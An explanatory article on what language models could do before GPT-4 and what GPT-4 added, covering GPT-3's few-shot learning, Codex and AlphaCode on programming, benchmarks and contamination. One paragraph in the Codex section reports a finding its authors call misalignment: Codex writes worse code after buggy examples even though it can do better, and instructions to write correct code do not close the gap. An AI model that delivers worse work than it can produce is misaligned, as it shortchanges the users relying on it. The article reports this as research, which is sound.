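# What AI models could already do before GPT-4, and what GPT-4 added

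## Which systems came before GPT-4, and how can they be compared with it?

GPT-4 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 takes text and images as input and answers in text. OpenAI had published an earlier model, GPT-3, in May 2020. Over the following two years, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind (a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company) described models that wrote computer programs, solved competition mathematics, explained jokes and controlled a robot arm.

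Whether GPT-4 could do anything new matters because many people in 2023 treated it as a reason for alarm. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days after the model's release, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and an early study of the same model as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". If the systems of 2020 to 2022 already had most of the abilities that worried the signatories, the grounds for concern had been public for some time before the letter.

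### How developers build and use a language model

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. Its developers start with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds, are random. They then train it in a loop, which Greene (2026) writes out in symbols in *Compression and Intelligence*. The network reads real text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program calculates a penalty from the probability given to the token that did come next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more likely. Developers repeat this over a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. They call this stage pretraining and the resulting model the base model. The number of calculations used in training is the model's training compute.

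The penalty is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives some probability to "chocolate". Take minus the natural logarithm of that probability: 0.69 if the probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, 0 if it was 1. Do the same at every position and average the results. For a text of T tokens,

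L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t after reading the tokens before it. Lower is better. Researchers also call L the log-perplexity, because e raised to the power L gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss early in its training with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to training compute.

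Greene shows that loss also measures compression. With logarithms to base 2, loss is the smallest average number of bits per token needed to store the text exactly using the model, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it more. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one process, and he proposes comparing developers by perplexity.

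Loss does not work well for comparing GPT-4 with its rivals of 2022. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss covers pretraining only, and that it varies with the data and with how each model splits text into tokens. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own internal code, which Google could not use to test its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models on one fixed sample of such code, but the series begins with GPT-3.5 and includes no other company's models. Loss also measures how well a model predicts tokens, as Raschka notes, so finding out whether a model can write a program requires tests of programming.

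A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or list more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text. Developers therefore add post-training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict those rankings. Training then adjusts the model toward answers that the second network scores highly. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

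Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and the user controls the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sorts prompts by the number of worked examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. The few-shot prompts in the paper typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could read at once. A few-shot prompt for translation into French, for instance, lists some English sentences with their French versions and ends with an English sentence for the model to translate. Few-shot learning (or in-context learning) leaves the parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on labeled examples of one task,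 usually thousands or more.

Two further techniques can raise a model's scores without extra training. With chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. With majority voting, the tester samples many answers to one question and keeps the most common one.

### The systems and their dates

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters.

| System | Made public | Developer | Parameters | Purpose |
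|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | General language model, built to test few-shot learning |
| Codex | July 2021 | OpenAI | Up to 12 billion | Writing Python programs |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | 8, 62 and 540 billion | General language model |
| Gato | May 2022 | DeepMind | 1.2 billion | One network for text, images, games and robot control |
| Minerva | June 2022 | Google | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Mathematics and science problems |
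| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | OpenAI | Not published | General language models between GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI | Not published | Conversation; the first version ran on GPT-3.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI | Not published | General language model that also accepts images |

Researchers made some of these systems by training earlier ones further. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made Codex by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. A separate production version ran GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code as they type. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made Minerva by training the three pretrained PaLM models further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific preprints and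 web pages containing mathematics, with a little general text mixed in.

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) introduced Gato in *A Generalist Agent*. They converted all its data, including images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints, into tokens and trained a single network on 604 tasks. They kept the network small, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so that it could control a real robot without delay.

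OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published record how much of GPT-4's advantage came from a larger model and how much from better data or methods.

The order in which models were released also doesn't fully show the order in which they were trained. In the system card, the safety document attached to the technical report, OpenAI states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. "Training" there must mean pretraining, since OpenAI adds in the same sentence that it has been improving the model ever since. In the release announcement, partly reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI wrote that it spent six months aligning the model, using lessons from ChatGPT and from adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave.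 The testers included more than 50 outside experts, whom OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022.

Google described Minerva about two months before GPT-4's pretraining ended, so the two models are nearly contemporaries. OpenAI had already had the base version of GPT-4 for about three months when it released ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, in November 2022. "Before GPT-4" therefore has to mean before its release. The earlier papers are good evidence of what an attentive outsider could have known by March 2023. They are weaker evidence of how the technology changed between generations, because a difference between Minerva and GPT-4 is partly a difference between two companies working at the same time.

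### Five tests

Five tests, which researchers call benchmarks, recur in the published results.

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional examinations. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), with questions that students had gathered from free sources online. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.
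- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built it to find out where language models go wrong in such reasoning.
- MATH has about 12,000 harder problems from middle and high school mathematics, many of them from competitions. One asks where the line through (5, 10) parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis. (The answer is −10.)
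- HumanEval has 164 Python exercises. The model reads the name and description of a function and has to write the function itself, which a computer then runs against an average of 7.7 automatic checks. One exercise asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The pass rate is the share of a model's programs that pass a problem's checks. Chen and colleagues wrote the exercises by hand because GitHub, where Codex's training data came from, already held solutions to many published problems.
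- BIG-bench, from 2022, is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers, in fields that include linguistics, physics and common sense. OpenAI discovered that portions of it had slipped into GPT-4's training data and left it out of the reported results, so the technical report offers no GPT-4 score to set beside those of earlier models.

Scores on the same test are comparable only if the testers used similar methods, and often they did not. The largest Minerva model, for example, scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% when the most common of 64 answers was used. Scores also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, whether the reasoning is written out, and whether the model has outside help. Earlier results on GSM8K often relied on a calculator, which Minerva did not have. Grading rules can also inflate scores. In testing Minerva, Lewkowycz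 and colleagues marked a solution correct whenever its final answer matched, even if the reasoning was poor.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 varied in several of these respects. The company gave the model five examples per prompt on MMLU and none on HumanEval. On GSM8K it used chain-of-thought prompts, and it had included part of that benchmark's practice problems in the pretraining data. This is close to contamination, in which the training data contains test questions or answers, but the practice problems are separate from the scored ones. OpenAI ran these benchmarks on the base model but used the post-trained model for its simulations of human exams, so the two sets of results come from slightly different systems.

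### Three ways of being new

Even a fair comparison of scores does not settle whether an ability was new, because people mean different things by "new." There are three possible verdicts.

An ability is new in kind if no earlier documented system showed it in any setting. The X-ray machine was new in kind because no earlier instrument had let a doctor see the bone inside a living patient's arm. An ability is new in combination if earlier systems showed it only separately, or only after special training or with extra machinery. The smartphone, for example, combined the telephone, camera and music player, which people already had as separate devices. An ability is better in degree if earlier systems showed it in the same way but less reliably. A car that starts every morning is better in degree than one that starts on most mornings.

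A general model that only equals Codex at programming still counts as "new in combination" if it does so without Codex's separate training on code. "New in kind" is a stricter standard, because a single earlier demonstration rules it out, even one that needed hundreds of sampled answers.

The word "documented" makes that standard easier to meet in one respect, because companies do not publish everything they have built, and for some abilities nobody may have run the relevant test on a model from 2022. A verdict of "new in kind" is therefore safest where researchers tried the same task on earlier systems and saw them fail. The verdicts also do not show how much an advance matters in practice. A lower failure rate is only a difference of degree, but a program-writing model that fails one time in three needs a programmer to check all its work, while one that fails one time in a thousand may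 not.

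## What did GPT-3 show about learning a task from a few examples?

Until 2020, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular task well usually fine-tuned it on thousands of examples. People normally need only an instruction and perhaps an example or two. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test whether a large enough model could also do a task from a description in the prompt, without further training.

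### How the experiment worked

One of their tasks was to recover a word after a computer had put a stray character between each of its letters. A short few-shot prompt for it looks like this:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
g!a r/d.e n = garden
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

The model has to complete the last line with "reciprocal". The prompt would be zero-shot without the two solved lines, and one-shot with only one of them. The few-shot prompts in the real test had 100 solved lines.

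The researchers trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of text. The name GPT-3 usually refers to only the largest. The researchers ran all eight on the same tests and kept the parameters fixed during testing. For most tasks, they drew the worked examples at random from a set of practice questions. Since the amount of training text was the same, training compute rose in proportion to size, about 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The results therefore show how the ability to use examples changes with model size.

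### What GPT-3 could do

TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, such as which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. Answering from memory, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with 64 examples. T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such questions, scored 50.1%. A fine-tuned system that could also look up passages in 21 million documents scored 68.0%. But on Natural Questions, another question set, GPT-3 scored 29.9% with 64 examples, while the best fine-tuned model that worked from memory scored 36.6%.

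Results for the eight models, all with few-shot prompts, show two different patterns of growth:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Removing stray characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
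| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100.0% | 67.2% |

Trivia knowledge improved with each increase in model size. Addition barely improved until 6.7 billion parameters, where the model got about one sum in eight right. Two sizes later, it got every sum right.

GPT-3 was less accurate at arithmetic with longer numbers. With few-shot prompts, the full model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. The examples helped, but it could already do 76.9% of two-digit additions from the question alone. To check whether it had memorized the answers, the researchers searched the training data for some of the problems and found 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests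 that it was calculating, though unreliably.

The letter puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt, because GPT-3 could hardly do them without examples. Its accuracy at removing stray characters from words rose from 8.3% with no examples to 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. It also improved a good deal at anagrams, but it scored only 0.4% at restoring words spelled backwards, even with 100 examples. These puzzles are hard for GPT-3 because it reads text as tokens, which are often most of a word, and does not see the letters separately.

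In another test, the researchers defined invented words and had GPT-3 use them in sentences. Given "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about getting one from an uncle and playing it at home. Given "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it produced the past tense "screeghed" in a slightly odd sentence. The researchers tried five words and reported every result. All five sentences were at least plausible, but that is too few to measure how reliably GPT-3 could do this.

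"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how well people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. GPT-3 was shown three real articles as examples, followed by the title and subtitle of a new one, and wrote the text. About 80 Americans each judged 25 short articles, roughly half written by people and half by the model. They correctly identified whether a person or the model had written an article 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest of the eight models and 86% for a deliberately bad one. A smaller trial with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. Readers were told not to look anything up, and false facts were among the main giveaways, so readers who checked would have done better.

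### Where it failed, and whether it had seen the tests

GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text. In ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool language models, the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing scores about 33%. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, while the best fine-tuned models scored 73.8%, 50.7% and 48.3%. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

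GPT-3 also did poorly on reading comprehension. On RACE, a set of English exams for schoolchildren, it got 46.8% of the high-school questions right, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. On QuAC, where the model answers a series of questions about a passage, it scored 44.3 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers, and the best system scored 74.4. The examples added only one to three points on either test. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause, because it reads text once from left to right and may struggle when a task requires going back over a passage.

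Contamination was also a risk, since GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet. The researchers had tried to delete test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. To measure the effect, they marked a test question as "dirty" if it shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long, with any training document, and scored GPT-3 again on only the clean questions.

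Removing questions that overlapped with the training data barely changed GPT-3's score on most tests. On TriviaQA it went from 71.2% to 71.3%. The largest concerns were PIQA, a test of everyday physics, where the score fell from 82.3% to 79.3%, and a set of pronoun puzzles, where 132 of the 273 were in the training data. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves out several tests entirely because the training data contained nearly all of their text. The method is strict about copied wording, but it would miss a rephrased question, and the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the ones removed. The results make wholesale memorization an unlikely explanation for GPT-3's scores, but they don't rule out smaller effects.

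### Does the model learn the task or recognize it?

A model may get a good few-shot score because it works out a new rule from the examples. Or the task may have appeared many times in its training text, so the examples only show it which task to do and in what format. Brown and colleagues raised this question and thought the answer varied by task. They wrote that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, while word scrambling was probably learned from the examples.

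GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, show how much examples can help without teaching a new skill. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, in a fill-in-the-blank format. It could already predict words, but it needed the examples to show that the answer is exactly one word long.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) is the best-known challenge to the idea that models learn a task from the examples in a prompt. Min, Lyu and colleagues gave models worked examples with random answers. If the task were to label film reviews as positive or negative, a glowing review in the prompt would be as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive", so the examples would not show which label fits which review. Yet across 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, and six models including GPT-3, accuracy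 usually fell by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the reviews with unrelated sentences lowered the scores of most of the models tested by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format a reply. They argued that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt under a strict definition of learning, but do under a looser one that includes adapting to a format.

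That argument has a gap, because random labels contain no rule to learn. A model might ignore them because it can't learn from labels, or because it falls back on what it already knows when the labels make no sense. Reversing every label is a fairer test, since the examples then follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the model knows. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on OpenAI and Google models that predate GPT-4. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that fully followed the reversed examples would get 0%, and one that ignored them would score as well as before.

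The reversal had little effect on small models. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggests that it followed neither the original labels nor the reversed ones consistently. Larger or newer models followed the reversed labels, so their accuracy fell further. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the InstructGPT family described below, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, and PaLM's dropped to as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. On two of the tasks, the smaller Codex models stayed near chance while the largest scored above 80%.

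*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects directly in GPT-3 and two other model families. Models of every size recognized a familiar task about equally well, and more examples did not help. Learning an unfamiliar pairing of inputs and labels improved with model size and the number of examples. This fits the results for reversed labels, and it explains how the random-label finding can be right about most of the models it covered and still be a poor guide to larger ones.

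Newer work supports the mixed answer but doesn't establish precisely how much a model learns. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that recognizing a task and learning one depend on different attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could learn reversed labels when the answer depended on a supplied text. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models that relied on the prompt alone "struggled severely" with reversed yes-or-no answers, while fine-tuned models did much better. The number of examples may explain some of the disagreement. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model adopted reversed labels for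 financial news, but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

Liu (2026) reproduced the random-label result in *In-Context Fixation*, then found that giving every example the same label made the models much less accurate. After eight animal descriptions all labeled "cat", a model also answers "cat" for an animal that barks and fetches sticks. In all six models, accuracy fell from 51–86% with balanced labels to 12% or less. When the labels were a mix of nonsense words, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

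Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a list of permitted answers. That seems right for these models, which had at most 8 billion parameters. But a person who saw eight items in a row marked "cat" might also guess that the answer is always "cat", so the models may be learning the wrong thing from a misleading prompt rather than failing to learn.

Years after GPT-4, models still often failed at tasks that required learning from the prompt. *CL-bench*, a benchmark published in February 2026, has 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge the model can only get from the prompt. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7% of them.

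### From examples to instructions

Few-shot prompting was awkward for ordinary users, who had to write several examples in a consistent format before asking their real question. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow written instructions instead, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method it later applied to GPT-4. It called the result InstructGPT.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on requests like those OpenAI's customers submitted. People read answers from two models and chose the better one. They preferred InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

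The small InstructGPT model did not know more than GPT-3, but people were judging whether an answer did what the request asked. GPT-3 was often able to do this but didn't. InstructGPT therefore shows that much of what users experienced as a more capable model could come from post-training, with no increase in size. Comparisons between raw GPT-3 and the finished GPT-4 are misleading because they mix an increase in ability with a change in how easily people could use that ability.

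Instruction training made PaLM worse at learning from examples that contradicted the usual meaning of words. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had trained on many tasks written as instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, but it kept to the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative". Even when every label in the prompt was reversed, its accuracy against the original labels did not fall below chance, as it would have if it had followed the examples.

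When GPT-4 arrived, OpenAI tested it with the same kinds of prompt. Few-shot learning was almost three years old by then, and following instructions without examples was about a year old. GPT-3 had left plenty of room for improvement, especially in comparing texts, reading long passages and calculating with more than three digits. It had also answered arithmetic problems without first writing out a chain of thought.

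## Could models write working programs before GPT-4?

GPT-3 could write simple Python functions from a description, although OpenAI had not trained it specially on code. Chen and colleagues suspected that a model with far more code in its training data would do much better, and built Codex to find out. (OpenAI reused the name in 2025 for a coding agent, which is a different product.)

### How Codex learned to program, and how HumanEval checked it

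In May 2020, the researchers collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub. They removed files that were probably machine-generated, then continued training GPT models on 100 billion tokens of the remaining code. The training task was still to predict the next token. To their surprise, starting from a GPT model instead of random parameters made training faster but did not make the final model better at writing programs.

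A model trained to predict the next token can learn to write programs because of how people lay out code. Python programmers often put a short description at the top of a function and the code below it. A model trained on millions of such files will tend to continue a description with matching code.

HumanEval's prompts use the same layout, usually with an example or two in the description. The checker runs each finished function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can do no harm. In the exercise on summing the odd numbers in even positions, the list 5, 8, 7, 1 must give 12. A program fails if any of its outputs is wrong.

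Researchers had often graded generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that this works badly, because correct and incorrect programs for the same exercise often got similar scores. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference solution.

### One attempt and the best of 100

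Codex picks each token partly at random, favoring likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a different program each time. Chen and colleagues therefore reported both the chance that a single program passes and the share of exercises for which at least one of 100 programs passes.

Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all of k attempts fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

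1 − 0.7ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of producing a working program, the chance that at least one works is 66% after three attempts, 83% after five, 97% after ten and 99.9% after twenty. But only about six of those twenty programs would work, and if nobody can tell which ones, a program picked at random still has a 30% chance of working.

Extra attempts help less when exercises differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues gave three examples on which the largest Codex model had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt. A hundred attempts make success on the 17% exercise almost certain, but they give only a 39% chance on the hardest one. With ten attempts per exercise, Codex solved 46.8% of the exercises, whereas it would have solved about 97% if it had had a 28.8% chance per attempt on every one.

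| Model | Parameters | One attempt | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (smaller version) | 12 billion | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-Neo and GPT-J were free models from outside OpenAI, trained on a mixture of text that was 8% GitHub code. Codex-S is Codex after further training on standalone functions known to be correct. The smallest Codex in the table beat GPT-J even though it had only a twentieth as many parameters, so on this test the training data mattered more than size.

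GPT-3's 0% score is from a 12-billion-parameter version, the same size as the largest Codex, not from the full GPT-3. Comparing this smaller GPT-3 with Codex shows how much training on code added at that size, but it doesn't show whether the full GPT-3 could ever write a working function.

The 72.3% also depends on already having tests, which a programmer who wants a tool to complete a line of code usually doesn't have. Chen and colleagues tried choosing among 100 programs without tests by taking the one whose tokens the model gave the highest probability on average. This raised Codex-S's score from 37.7% to 44.5%, far short of the 77.5% it reached with tests.

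Researchers at Microsoft found a better way to choose among a model's programs. In *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the model writes tests as well as programs. The method runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they pass, so two programs that pass the same three tests score 6 and beat a lone program that passes four. The final answer is any program from the top group. The idea is that correct programs agree, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.

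Code-davinci-002, a stronger successor to the first Codex models, solved 47.0% of the HumanEval exercises with one attempt and 65.8% when one program was chosen from 100 attempts. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the exercises, so by July 2022 the main difficulty was finding the correct program among the wrong ones.

### Where Codex failed

Codex did badly when a description had several steps. Chen and colleagues made artificial exercises by chaining simple instructions, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character from the string". A human programmer who can chain two such instructions can normally chain ten, but each extra instruction cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with one instruction would succeed 9% to 20% of the time with three.

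Codex also mixed up which operation applied to which variable. One prompt asked for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex changed y and x correctly but left w unchanged and returned only z times w. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory programming course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex did, even though Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any student reads.

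Security was another weakness. When asked for code that sets up encryption, Codex models of every size often gave answers that experts agree are unsafe, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. The larger models were not clearly better. Codex had learned to reproduce the many insecure practices in public code.

Codex wrote worse code when the prompt began with subtly buggy code than when it began with correct examples, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code did not remove the gap. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment because the model was able to do better and did not. They attributed it to training on text prediction, which leads a model to write code resembling what came before, whether or not that helps the user. They expected the problem to get worse with larger models.

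In OpenAI's misuse tests, Codex was worse than even basic scanning tools at finding security flaws, and the researchers judged that it did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware.

### AlphaCode in programming contests

HumanEval exercises mostly describe what the function should do, and the model only has to translate that into code. Contest problems are harder because the contestant must also invent the method. Codex solved 0.02% of the competition-level problems in another benchmark, APPS, with one attempt at each, and 3.2% with 1,000.

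In one contest problem, a person types a string of letters but may press Backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the previous one. The program has to decide whether the person can end up with a second string. For example, the person can turn "ababa" into "ba" but not into "bb". The program also has to be fast, since the strings may have 100,000 letters.

DeepMind built AlphaCode for problems like this. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained models with up to 41 billion parameters on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in a dozen languages, then on about 13,000 past contest problems with correct and incorrect solutions. For each new problem the system worked in three steps:

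1. It wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, it put random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt.
2. It ran them on the example inputs and outputs in the problem statement, which contestants can also see. This eliminated about 99% of the programs. For roughly a tenth of the problems, none survived.
3. It ran the survivors on new inputs written by another model, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

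The third step relies on the same observation as CodeT, that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones vary.

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on all ten contests with more than 5,000 participants that the website Codeforces held between 1 and 28 December 2021. They simulated its participation rather than entering it live, and submitted its programs to Codeforces, which checked them against its own hidden tests. On average, 54.3% of the human participants did better than AlphaCode, with a range of 20.9% to 73.9% across the contests. The researchers estimated its rating at 1238, higher than 72% of the users who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

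These placings depend on assumptions about speed, because contestants lose points for slow answers. AlphaCode's average placing would have been in the top 48.4% if it had submitted every answer immediately, and in the top 77.2% if it had taken as long as possible. It mostly solved the easier problems in each contest.

Memorization is unlikely to explain AlphaCode's contest results. All its training data had appeared online by 14 July 2021, months before the contests, and copying complete solutions from that data would not have solved any of the problems the researchers used for development. Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov said in DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) that the system had performed "at the level of a promising new competitor".

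AlphaCode needed an enormous number of attempts to get its results. The best system solved 21.0% of the development problems when it chose ten submissions from 1,000 programs, and 34.2% when it chose them from a million. Yujia Li told the technology news site GeekWire that AlphaCode solved around 30% of problems in ten submissions, while top programmers solve more than 90% in one.

### What GPT-4 added

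OpenAI gave GPT-4 one attempt at each HumanEval exercise.

| System | HumanEval | How it produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 26.2% | One attempt |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | One attempt |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | One attempt |
| GPT-3.5 with CodeT | 65.8% | One program chosen from 100 |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | One attempt |

The fourth row is the result for code-davinci-002, which OpenAI counts as a GPT-3.5 model. With one attempt each, GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 with one attempt scored only about one point higher than GPT-3.5 when a good selection program chose from 100 of GPT-3.5's attempts. Even that point is doubtful, because OpenAI found 25% of the HumanEval exercises in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the rest. The two scores also come from slightly different prompts, because the Microsoft researchers deleted the example inputs and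 outputs from the exercise descriptions. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 with one attempt did about as well as GPT-3.5 with 100 attempts and selection. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's pass rates on most groups of these exercises before it finished training the model.

HumanEval's checks also let some broken programs through. Li and colleagues read one passing program for each of 50 exercises that one of their smaller models had passed when given 200 attempts at each, and about 30% of the programs were wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) raised the average number of checks per exercise from about 10 to 775. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. These scores are higher than OpenAI's, probably in part because OpenAI tested the base model and the public could use only the post-trained one. Both models lost about the same proportion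 of their passes, so lenient checks inflate the scores but don't explain GPT-4's lead.

The lead was wider on LeetCode, a website where programmers practice problems for job interviews.

| LeetCode problems | GPT-3.5 solved | GPT-4 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 (7%) |

GPT-4 solved about two and a half times as many easy and medium problems as GPT-3.5. On hard problems both models nearly always failed.

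GPT-4 was still very weak at programming contests. OpenAI estimated its Codeforces rating at 392, against 260 for GPT-3.5, both below the 5th percentile of human contestants. The company sensibly used ten recent contests, since critics suspected that GPT-4 had memorized older Codeforces problems. Each model had ten attempts at each problem. OpenAI then calculated the rating that a contestant would settle at by repeating the same performance. The models solved no problems in about half of the simulated contests, which counts as a rating of 0 and pulls the average down sharply. In its best single contest, GPT-4 reached about 1300, and GPT-3.5 about 1000.

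AlphaCode's rating of 1238 and GPT-4's 392 are not quite comparable, because the two teams calculated ratings differently and AlphaCode chose its ten submissions from a vast number of programs, while GPT-4 had only ten attempts. Still, in March 2023 the strongest published evidence of a machine solving new contest problems came from AlphaCode, a specialized system that was already a year old.

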